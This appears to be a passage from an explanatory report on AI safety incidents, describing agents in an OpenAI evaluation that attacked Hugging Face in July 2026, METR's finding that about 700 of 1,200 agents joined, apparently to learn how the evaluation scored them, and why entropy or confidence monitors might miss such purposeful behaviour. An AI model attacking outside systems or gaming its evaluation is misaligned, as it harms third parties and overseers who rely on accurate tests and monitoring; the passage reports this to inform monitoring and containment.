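In a more serious incident, agents in an OpenAI evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, on July 11–13, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI found on July 20, a week after the attack ended, that its agents had likely carried it out. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the incident as a reason to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training.

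The evaluation organisation METR independently examined the Hugging Face incident. It reported in August 2026 that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that their actions seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation scored them.

The agents in both cases acted coherently and purposefully. Once an agent has adopted a goal, the next step towards it may be a likely continuation of the text, with the same low entropy and high confidence as ordinary work. An entropy limit or confidence threshold may therefore not have flagged either case. In the long-task incident, the text was a clearer signal, because the model stated its purpose openly in its reasoning and in its comments to the user.
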